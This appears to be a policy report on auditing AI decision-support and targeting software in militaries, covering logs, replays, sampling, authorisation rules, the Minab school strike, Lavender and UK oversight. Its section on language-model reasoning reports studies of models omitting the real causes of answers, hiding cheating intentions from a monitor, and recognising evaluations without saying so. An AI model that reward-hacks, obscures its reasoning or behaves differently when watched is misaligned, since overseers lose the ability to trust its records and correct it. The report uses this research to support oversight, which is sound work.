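Updates are the most obvious obstacle to reproducing a system's past output, because the auditor needs the old model, the old code around it, and sometimes the same type of chip. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the supplier may have deleted the old version unless the contract required it to keep a copy. A model that learns from soldiers' reactions may have no fixed version to go back to.

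Randomness is a bigger problem for language models, which usually choose each word partly by chance. Even if engineers save the starting number for the random choices, tiny rounding differences between computers can change one word, and everything after it may then change too. The auditor should therefore rerun the decision many times. If an agent recommends the strike in 97 of 100 reruns, the original result was typical, but if it does so in only 55, the recommendation was close to a coin toss and the captain should have known that.

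Missing data can make a replay fail even when the software is completely predictable. The software may have looked something up in a database that has since changed, or the brigade may have stored the radar tracks without their order of arrival, which could determine whether the fusion software drew one truck or two. A replay also can't reproduce the captain's situation, which may have included fatigue or a colonel on the radio.

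Programme offices should look for gaps in their logs before an accident happens. They could replay a few recommendations every week, while the system version that produced them still exists and engineers can still add whatever the log lacks.

### Can a language model's reasoning serve as a record?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not describe what actually determined the answer. For example, an agent in the brigade's software might write that it chose drone 3 for its small warhead, because the village was close. An auditor couldn't get such an explanation from an image-recognition model, but something else may have determined the agent's choice.

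A model's written reasoning can be convincing and still leave out what caused its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In most of these cases, an auditor reading the reasoning would have found a plausible explanation with the real cause missing. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents, because these models are now old and answering quiz questions is very different from working in a headquarters.

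Good evidence also supports keeping a record of an agent's reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the model heavily to avoid reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning and kept cheating. A supplier that trains a military agent to produce reassuring reasoning could make the record unreliable without making the agent any safer.

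In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 usually recognised when it was being evaluated but rarely said so.

An auditor should treat an agent's written reasoning much like a witness statement. A statement that the agent was ignoring the list of protected sites is a strong reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the agent respected the list. The auditor can also test the explanation by replaying the decision with the village moved ten kilometres away. If the agent still chooses drone 3, the warhead may not have been the real reason, although drone 3 might also have been the nearest.

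The log should keep the agent's actions separate from its reasoning and include every file it opened, every query it ran and every order it tried to send. Some suppliers give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the log should also show whether it contains the original text or a summary.

### How many records to check

A busy headquarters will produce more recommendations than anyone can review. Suppose the software made 5,000 last month and the auditors have time for 300, which they choose at random. If a fault affected 100 of the 5,000, they will almost certainly see it. The chance that all 100 faulty records fall outside the sample is

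(4,700 × 4,699 × … × 4,601) / (5,000 × 4,999 × … × 4,901) ≈ 0.002,

so the chance of catching at least one is 99.8%. If the fault affected only five recommendations, the chance of catching one is

1 − (4,700 × 4,699 × 4,698 × 4,697 × 4,696) / (5,000 × 4,999 × 4,998 × 4,997 × 4,996) ≈ 0.27.

If five of 5,000 records are faulty, auditors who check a random sample of 300 have a 27% chance of finding at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to review about 2,250 records. If they find nothing wrong in the 300, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 50 of the 5,000 were faulty. That isn't very reassuring for targeting software, since five mistaken strikes on homes would be a disaster.

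Auditors are more likely to catch faults if they have some idea where the faults might be. Say the software made 400 of the recommendations while a feed was down. The auditors could take a random sample of 200 records from that group and 100 from the other 4,600. If all five faulty records are among the 400, the chance of catching at least one rises to 97%. The sample of 100 still has about an 89% chance of catching a fault that affects 100 of the other 4,600 records. Auditors could also sample heavily from approvals made within ten seconds and from late changes of target.

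The 27% figure holds only if the auditors recognise every fault in the records they examine. If they notice only half of the faulty records, it falls to about 14%. The auditors should choose the sample themselves, after the headquarters has sent its digest to the outside body, so that nobody can alter the chosen records first.

### Authority to operate

The Pentagon's authorising officials can already keep software off a network for lacking a proper log, because they grant or refuse each system's authority to operate (ATO). Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), the department's organisations may run only systems with a current ATO. The rule applies however the department bought the system, including through an OTA.

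The programme's staff first rate how much harm would follow if the system leaked information, someone altered its data, or it stopped working. They choose and install security controls to match, and an assessor checks whether the controls work. The authorising official then receives the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can permit testing only, grant an authorisation to operate (ATO) with or without conditions, or refuse. Monitoring is supposed to continue for as long as the system runs.

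The official who authorises a system must be a government employee with relevant expertise, so a supplier can't authorise its own product. But the official also approves the choice of assessor and how independent the assessor must be. An auditor short of time should start with the list of weaknesses, because it is the programme's own account of what is wrong. The auditor should then check how many of the promised dates for fixing them have passed.

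An ATO concerns cyber risk, so a system can have one even if its launcher model is usually wrong. An ATO can also go out of date. The Department of Defense conceded in a 2022 memo to senior leaders, *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*, that its organisations concentrated on obtaining ATOs and fell short on monitoring risk afterwards. The Department of War has since announced a replacement for the whole framework, which it criticised for relying too much on "static checklists". The new approach uses automated monitoring and real-time dashboards. That suits software that changes every week, but a dashboard can only display what engineers have chosen to measure, so it won't show misuse if nobody logs what users do.

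### The Army's 2025 memo on NGC2

The clearest public example of missing records comes from the NGC2 prototype, the subject of a memo by Gabriele Chiulli dated 5 September 2025, which Breaking Defense obtained and reported on at the start of October. As Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" and described an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process".

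The passage on records said, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The Army also could not verify that the software was secure. According to the Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg carried, Chiulli rated the system "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access". The lack of a log made the lack of access control worse, because investigators would have struggled to find out who had opened or misused classified information.

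The memo also reported that one outside application on the platform had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and that three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Code scanners often flag weaknesses that turn out to be harmless, so those larger counts are less certain evidence of a problem than the lack of a user log.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, replied that the Army had helped the programme office and the vendor sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and "put mitigations in place". *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) described the risks as resolved, which goes further than Garciga's words, because a mitigation reduces a risk but may not remove it. Neither Garciga's statement nor Anduril's, as quoted, mentions user logs.

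To the Army's credit, its own official found these faults and wrote them down plainly. Anduril had a prototype working in a field test only eight weeks after winning the contract. But leaving logging until later is a bad idea, because engineers have to make dozens of applications from different companies write compatible entries, and they can never recover the records of trials that ran without a log.

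Several fixes followed. According to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Army leaders called identity and access management, which establishes who a user is and what that user may open, key to the platform. Axios reported that by August 2026 security teams were scanning applications continuously, and that Army Cyber Command had spent a year assessing the platform's defences and passing its findings to the developers. The monitoring tools that quarantined a suspicious application must be recording at least some of what applications do. But these measures mainly target intruders and faulty code, and it is not publicly known whether NGC2 now keeps enough detail to reconstruct an officer's approval of a strike.

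Making the software easier to log into could weaken the record. Major General Ellis told Axios that an early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to change this, and soldiers now log in once. The change was necessary because soldiers who can't get into the software will find a way around it. But if a crew shares one tablet, the log may name whoever logged in that morning instead of the person who approved a strike. Requiring a badge or a short code only for strike approvals would solve most of the problem.

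GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army's evaluation of a January-to-February trial left a review of system vulnerabilities to later events. GAO's own review covered user needs, schedule and cost, so it doesn't settle the question about logs. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the software by the end of fiscal year 2032. Anduril and Lockheed Martin have each built a software prototype for a different division, so auditors may have to compare two kinds of log.

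The Army has been stricter about its financial systems. The U.S. Army's *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (2025), which Garciga issued less than two weeks before Chiulli's memo, calls for denying an ATO to financial reporting systems that fail a cyber audit inspection. There is a good reason not to apply this rule to software in combat, where switching off a brigade's map could kill soldiers, but that reason doesn't apply to a prototype on a firing range in Colorado.

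The September 2026 instruction on software may not close this gap either, because it exempts software that the department funds as research or prototyping until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. A prototype like the one Chiulli assessed could therefore go through its trials without the evidence the instruction requires, although it would still need permission to run on the network.

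An auditor with access could settle the question about NGC2's logs in an afternoon. They would pick one recommendation at random from the July 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, ask the Army for all its records of that recommendation, and check which of the eight items in the first table are missing.

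## Checking use in operations and investigating harm

By the time a captain sees a recommendation, other people have bought the software, tested it and written the rules for it. The remaining checks are on the particular strike. They are older than the software but now depend on it for much of their information.

### The checks before a strike

Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when it may attack, what it may attack and who must approve. They are usually classified. The brigade's rules might require two independent sources before anyone attacks a vehicle, and the software might count them. If another headquarters reported the truck after watching the brigade's own drone video, the captain's screen could show two sources when there is only one.

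Planners develop deliberate targets over days or months and keep them on a list until a commander orders the attack. Dynamic targets, such as a truck under trees, turn up during an operation, and someone has to approve them within minutes. Software can help with both kinds. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said that Maven helped identify the top targets in the Iran campaign and choose weapons for them. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. An auditor should ask which work the software shortened, because an hour spent reading an intelligence file is a safety check, while copying coordinates from one program to another is not.

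Legal advisers may have only seconds to comment on a strike. In a hypothetical scenario in The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide on a target proposed by an ally's AI model, and the legal officer gets 30 of them. The Cove suggests a script of five questions for the lawyer. The most useful is whether the target is lawful on the evidence available without the AI, because nobody can answer it by repeating what the screen shows. But a lawyer can hardly find separate evidence in 30 seconds, so someone has to prepare it beforehand.

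A collateral damage estimate predicts the harm to civilians and their buildings. Planners take the area that the weapon endangers, list the buildings in it, and look up how many people are likely to be in each type of building at the time of the strike. The American method has five levels of detail and estimates casualties only at the last. Software does the geometry quickly and well, but the result also depends on how the database classifies each building. Suppose a missile endangers two buildings, and the table assigns three people to a storehouse and 170 to a primary school. If the database lists the school as a second storehouse, the estimate is six people instead of 173.

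The no-strike list names protected places such as hospitals and schools. Coordination software can display these places on the map and warn anyone who aims near one, but only if they are on the list. An auditor can test how complete the list is without access to the model, by picking 200 schools and clinics at random from public maps of the area and checking whether each is listed. If 20 are missing, the list probably omits 7% to 15% of the schools and clinics in the area.

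These checks protect civilians much better if they rely on different information. If four checks each independently catch 80% of mistaken targets, only 0.2^4 of the mistakes, or about one in 600, get past them all. But if all four rely on the same outdated database record, a mistake that passes one may pass the rest, and as many as one in five could get through. An auditor should trace where each approver's information came from instead of counting approvals.

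### When human approval is a real check

An approval is a check only if the person can discover that the software is wrong and then stop the strike. Both take time, and published strike figures give a rough idea of how much was available. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds on average. The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages one every 253 seconds.

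Each target may have had more than 86 seconds of thought, because several teams presumably worked at once. With ten approval posts staffed around the clock, each target on the first day could have had over 14 minutes. If the approvers also rejected one proposal in five, they would have had to examine 1,250, at about 11 and a half minutes each. Planners may also have prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. The number of posts, the share of proposals rejected and the age of the target files are not public, so an auditor would need the logs to calculate the real figure.

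Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets and that mistakes will follow. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a more gradual problem. As software takes over the filtering and ranking, the officer goes from deciding to supervising, and automation bias sets in. The same data systems may later report on the results, so staff infer what a strike did without observing it. The essay presents no data, but some experiments support its argument.

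In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments on simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not trained officers, and the task was hard enough that they had good reason to doubt themselves, but an officer looking at a blurred image of a truck may have similar reason for doubt.

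In a study also published in 2024, Lauren Kahn and Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. After a short introductory course, a captain might therefore trust AI more without being much better at spotting its errors.

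A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick is relevant to the launchers that software misses. Students performed a simulated flight task, some with a reliable but imperfect automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users missed it 41% of the time, while people without the aid missed such events 3% of the time. None of these experiments gives an error rate for a real headquarters. To measure that, testers would have to plant errors in front of its own officers.

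In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Others argue that software reduces error, because people make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 passengers. Software doesn't tire, and it can compare old and new satellite pictures of thousands of sites, which no team of analysts has time to do. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster.

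This is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (2026), a companion analysis of Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI. The software may not have caused the rise, since President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began. A fair test would compare similar strikes with and without the software, which would require access to classified records.

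Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in which Maven did play a part. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave no information about whether the men inside were fighters, so a person still had to judge that.

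### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike came at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security identified the missiles as Tomahawks, which only the United States was known to be using in the war. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Other counts range from 156 to 182.

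The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's study of satellite images found that a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, Air Force Times reported. The school had its own website, so anyone who looked it up before the war could have learned that it was a school.

The American investigation began normally, with staff completing the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, a review of whether a strike hit its intended target and what it damaged, within a week. The early results pointed to a US strike. In March, a general from outside Central Command began an independent investigation. The findings went to Central Command in April, although its own strike was under investigation.

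The next standard stage is a full review of the intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). CNN found that nobody had ordered one by early July, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* recounted. CNN's anonymous sources disagreed about why. One said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's account of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director lost his job. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews with people involved, even though commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them.

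The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officials thought ordinary human error was a likely explanation for the strike and new technology an unlikely one. Later, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share data. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

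AI's role is much less certain. O'Connor mentions reports that blame over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. Over-reliance could mean that staff trusted a faulty recommendation, or only that they assumed the software would have caught an outdated record. Earlier reports said that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times said it helped officers identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Neither account establishes that Claude proposed the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had been used to identify the school, and no public answer has settled the question.

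| Possible cause | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The target record was years out of date | Strong: leaks from the US inquiry and the UN mission agree | The record and its history of changes |
| Planners never received the analyst's note | One newspaper's account of the inquiry | The note, and a list of who could open it |
| Commanders ignored warnings about old data | Anonymous officials | The warnings and the replies |
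| Maven selected the school or ranked it highly | None published | Maven's log for that target |
| Someone switched off or ignored a warning about the record's age | None published | The settings and screens used for the strike |
| A chatbot chose the school | Early reports that later findings did not bear out | The model's inputs and outputs |

heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* followed the chatbot theory as it weakened. The fifth row comes from Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, which points out that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt planners to get newer pictures. If Maven did hold the old record, the institute argues, the people who configured it had failed to prevent an avoidable error. That is a fair criticism, but it depends on facts that the Pentagon has not released.

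Outside investigators have judged the strike more harshly than American officials have. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the attack was a war crime. It found that US forces had not updated their databases or confirmed that the building was military, and that they struck despite knowing of a substantial risk that it was civilian, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev, so it reached its conclusion without the American files. Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, which could be true even if the mission is right, because recklessness does not require intent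 to hit a school.

Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the November elections. On 26 November, after the elections and almost nine months after the strike, the findings were still unpublished. By comparison, the military took less than seven months to publish a redacted investigation after American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015.

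### Target-generating software in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system differs from the Minab case because the software itself allegedly produced the names of people to attack. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers had described a list of up to 37,000 suspected fighters, an error rate of about 10%, and approvals that took around 20 seconds.

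Israel's army, which describes Lavender as a database for analysts, called the figures "baseless in fact". The Cove points out that a clear approval procedure is needed whoever is right about the figures.

If the disputed figures are right, one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. A 10% error rate would put 3,700 people on the list by mistake, and even a 1% rate would put 370 there. These are not estimates of deaths, since the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. An auditor would need to know how many names officers rejected, what evidence they saw beyond the software's, and how the army measured the error rate.

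Israel's military lawyers mainly examine individual incidents. A fact-finding team under the General Staff collects information on unusual strikes and passes it to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who can open a criminal investigation. The army can move quickly, as it did in April 2024, when it published findings and dismissed two officers four days after drone strikes killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. That case involved one convoy, foreign victims and heavy pressure from allies.

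A review of one strike may show why officers attacked a car, but not how often a model wrongly marks people as fighters. Measuring that would require checking a sample from the whole list, including people nobody attacked. The State Comptroller, Israel's national auditor, seems suited to this because it already audits the army. The public record does not make clear whether the comptroller or the military lawyers have examined Lavender's error rates.

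### An investigation in order

Suppose the truck the brigade struck in the earlier example turns out to have been a grain lorry, and the strike killed the farmer driving it.

Investigators should first preserve the records. Drone video may be lost within days, and the supplier may hold some of the logs. Someone from outside the brigade should copy the logs, video, radio recordings and chat messages within hours, and order the supplier to delete nothing. Investigators should also ask villagers for their photographs and phone videos, which may be the only evidence the brigade doesn't control.

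Next, engineers freeze the software version, along with its settings, target records and no-strike list. Other units can keep using the software unless the fault looks common. If a database error caused the strike, someone should correct it immediately to protect other people, but keep a copy of the wrong entry so that the correction doesn't destroy the evidence.

Investigators should then interview the captain, the drone pilot, the lawyer and the analysts separately, before anyone sees a replay, because people easily mistake what they learned later for what they knew at the time. They should ask how many alerts the captain had handled that day and what would have happened after a refusal. Villagers can tell them what the lorry was doing there.

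Restricting these interviews protects a possible prosecution, but it can also keep other units from learning about a dangerous fault. To deal with this after a crash, the US Air Force runs a confidential safety investigation and a separate legal one. The same arrangement would suit targeting software. The safety team could warn every headquarters about old target records within a week, while the legal team took months to determine who was to blame.

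Investigators can then replay the frozen software to help separate the causes. In the farmer's case, the lorry might drop off the captain's list if they removed only the patrol's old report, and also if they corrected only the model's label. Each fault would then have been necessary for the lorry to be listed, and arguing over whether the model was 60% or 70% to blame would be pointless.

To test the captain's decision, investigators could show the same screen, at the same pace, to 20 other captains who have not heard about the strike. If 17 approve the strike, replacing this captain would do little good, and the screen or the workload needs to change. If only two approve it, investigators should examine the captain's own conduct or training more closely.

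The report should state which causes the evidence establishes, which remain possible and which records were missing. It should have an unclassified summary that the farmer's family can read. A general from outside the command under investigation is a good choice to write the report, but that command shouldn't control when the findings come out.

Correction should extend beyond a single headquarters. Once investigators know that an old record caused a strike, staff should search for every other target with a record of the same age, check past strikes that relied on such records, and report the fault to the incident repository that Congress is considering, if it is created. Someone independent should test the fix before the case is closed.

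No American rule requires these steps. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson complains that grave civilian harm does not automatically lead to a pause, an independent audit and a public account. Pausing all of Maven would be hard to justify in a war, since it might cut off information to units that had nothing to do with the strike. Pausing only the attacks that rely on the suspect data would be much easier to justify. After Minab, for example, commanders could have paused attacks on every fixed target whose record nobody had checked for several years.

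### The Pentagon's civilian harm offices

The Pentagon created offices for much of this work. Its August 2022 action plan on civilian harm followed a series of mistaken strikes, including one in Kabul that killed ten civilians. The plan set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and train staff, and put specialists in the commands that run operations. Congress wrote the centre into law in the 2023 defence act.

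In March 2025 press reports described the department's plans to close the centre and the policy office that worked with it. No single commander's staff has the job of noticing that six commands have made the same mistake, though supporters of the cuts could argue that commanders and their lawyers already have to protect civilians and that another office slows them down. Because the centre exists in law, the department can't properly abolish it alone, but it can cut the staff to very few people. An auditor should ask how many staff now assess civilian harm and whether any of them can open Maven's records.

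Such staff would also be useful before armed forces buy the software. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces don't get features that prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them. A harm office could require a warning when a target record is more than a year old, or an automatic comparison with recent satellite images. Lewis thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

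### Who can be held responsible

Under the law on mistaken strikes, it is easier to hold states responsible than individuals. A captain who killed the farmer after honestly and reasonably mistaking the lorry for a launcher has probably not committed a war crime. Courts judge such decisions on the information reasonably available at the time. The captain would be in a much weaker position if he or she had ignored an on-screen warning about the old report.

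Commanders are responsible if they order an unlawful attack. They may also be responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they had information that should have alerted them and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish the crimes. The Cove traces this duty to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and to customary law. A test report showing that most alerts are false or a written warning about old target records could be such information. But there has to be a crime, so a chain of honest mistakes may leave nobody criminally responsible.

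The UN mission found that US forces had acted recklessly at Minab, but international courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court, so any case would probably fall to the American military, which disciplined 16 people over the Kunduz hospital strike without bringing criminal charges.

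A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no one is convicted, and it can't avoid that responsibility by blaming the software. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission called for full compensation for victims. The mission can't make Washington pay, and American courts usually reject claims arising from combat abroad.

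Suppliers have strong protection from liability in the United States. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor is generally not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives companies a good reason to report a model's weaknesses in writing. It is less clear what counts as a reasonably precise specification for software that changes every week, or for a programme like early Maven, whose officials admitted that it began without well-defined requirements.

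## How other countries and alliances check these systems

Most governments publish less than the United States does about how they check coordination software. Britain is a useful comparison because its main policy applies to AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. Countries that buy software abroad and alliances that share it also have to check a product that someone else built and may change.

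### Britain's policy on dependable AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI throughout British defence. Its examples include image recognition, learning algorithms in command and control, and decision support tools that draw up plans or divide tasks between crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The brigade's ranking software might fall outside the American Directive 3000.09, but the British policy would clearly cover it.

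Each of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). By October 2025, 17 had done so, including the Army, the office that charts the seas and a state-owned steelmaker. According to *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a ministry paper, these officers make sure that other people are responsible for testing and certifying systems, and that problems reach the right level. They don't test or certify systems themselves, so an auditor who wants the launcher model's error rate should ask the RAISO for the name of whoever measured it.

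Project teams rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, combining how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
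| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

A weakness of this rating is that it measures the risk left over if the planned safeguards work as intended. Suppose the brigade's software starts out as a severe risk, but the Army lists "a captain checks every alert" as a safeguard and lowers the rating to moderate. The Army can then approve the software on its own authority. If captains spend only eight seconds on each alert, the safeguard doesn't work and the case should have gone to the second permanent secretary. An auditor should redo the rating using results from tests with captains.

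JSP 936 uses "must" for duties and "should" for recommendations. Teams must test an updated model for both its old and new behaviour. They must also state who is accountable in each agreed context of use, and reassess human control when the context changes, such as when a model moves from the desert to a city. But several safeguards that matter for a ranking tool are only recommendations. These include identifying sources an officer could use besides the AI's advice, having an expert check the output before risky decisions, and setting up independent ethics assurance on large or risky projects.

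The policy also requires the ministry to take a system in operation out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This is close to the stop rule that American critics want. Teams set their own performance targets, so an auditor should check that they wrote down the acceptable bounds before the system entered use.

Once a year, the board of each organisation must send the second permanent secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor can check. The public gets a summary. The October 2025 summary described the ministry's work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage" and concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity. That conclusion is based on the organisations' own statements. The summary also assesses how mature the organisations are, not how well any system works, so outsiders can't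 learn from it whether a British targeting tool has ever failed a check.

Some of the supporting guidance is late. The policy's cover note calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools for following it did not yet exist. A handbook for practitioners came out in 2026, with templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and risks, and a separate template for the whole system. Its part on law and ethics was still unfinished when the law firm Burges Salmon reviewed it (Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*). The ministry also has an ethics panel that includes outside critics. In May 2024 the panel discussed how urgent purchases might need to change for AI (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, 2024). Teams are most likely to skip steps when a purchase is urgent.

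Britain's planned "digital targeting web" will be a good test of the policy. The 2025 defence review promised that it would connect sensors with weapons by 2027, and the Army tried out related software, called Asgard, in Estonia in 2025. No error rates or ethical risk ratings for Asgard appear to be public.

Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry out Britain's legal weapons reviews. The centre described its method in 2016 but keeps the reviews private. JSP 936 separately requires teams to get legal advice at the start of every AI project and at relevant later stages, so lawyers are involved even if nobody considers the software a weapon. But this advice can be much narrower than a weapons review, so an auditor should ask which one the lawyers provided.

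### What British auditors and MPs can see

The National Audit Office (NAO) audits the government for Parliament. It has a legal right to the documents it reasonably needs, though it may not question the merits of a policy. It could ask whether the Army's targeting software works as well as the contract promised, but not whether the Army should have such software.

An auditor's right to documents is of little use if the auditor doesn't know what to ask for, and a secret targeting programme could stay hidden for that reason. According to Bancroft's *Afghans still at risk from fresh data breach*, the ministry ran a secret evacuation scheme after a data breach exposed Afghans who had sought sanctuary in Britain, and it didn't tell the NAO. In November 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, told the ministry to agree on how it would keep MPs and the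 auditor informed in similar situations. The committee also asked the ministry to write within a month about the steps it had taken, according to a 2026 response published by HM Treasury.

The House of Commons Defence Committee depends heavily on the goodwill of ministers. In the committee's *Introductory Session with the Secretary of State for Defence* (2024), Defence Secretary John Healey offered closed briefings on matters he could not discuss openly. By March 2025 the committee's chair was thanking him for classified and secret sessions, according to the transcript of the committee's *Defence in the grey zone* (2025). But that same month the chair complained that the ministry was reluctant to give details of its forces' readiness, although a general had earlier assured the committee that it could have classified readiness data (UK Defence Journal's *Defence Committee presses MOD for greater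 transparency*). Briefings also fall short of an audit because officials choose what to show, and an auditor needs to choose which records to examine.

The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) has a stronger position because it exists by statute and its members routinely see highly classified material. It oversees Defence Intelligence, which is part of the ministry, but not the armed forces in general. If Defence Intelligence supplied an old target record and an Army captain acted on it, this committee could examine the record, but the captain's approval would be a matter for the Defence Committee.

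The Public Accounts Committee warned in *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending* (2024) that nobody in Parliament properly examined sensitive spending on nuclear weapons and special forces. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, the MPs pointed to Norway, where a parliamentary committee can receive reports on classified defence spending. In June 2026 the UK Government (2026) agreed to seek a new committee, but only for the nuclear programme, so it would not cover targeting software. The committee would meet in private, receive the relevant NAO reports, and give its findings only to the prime minister and defence secretary. A similar committee for secret software would help, though it would need technical staff as well as clearances.

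### Australia, the Netherlands and China

Australia described its legal weapons reviews in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. A second paper in 2019 placed the review within a series of controls that runs from design through training and rules of engagement to the assessment of a strike. This makes sense for coordination software, because a lawyer who approves it can't know how captains will use it two years later.

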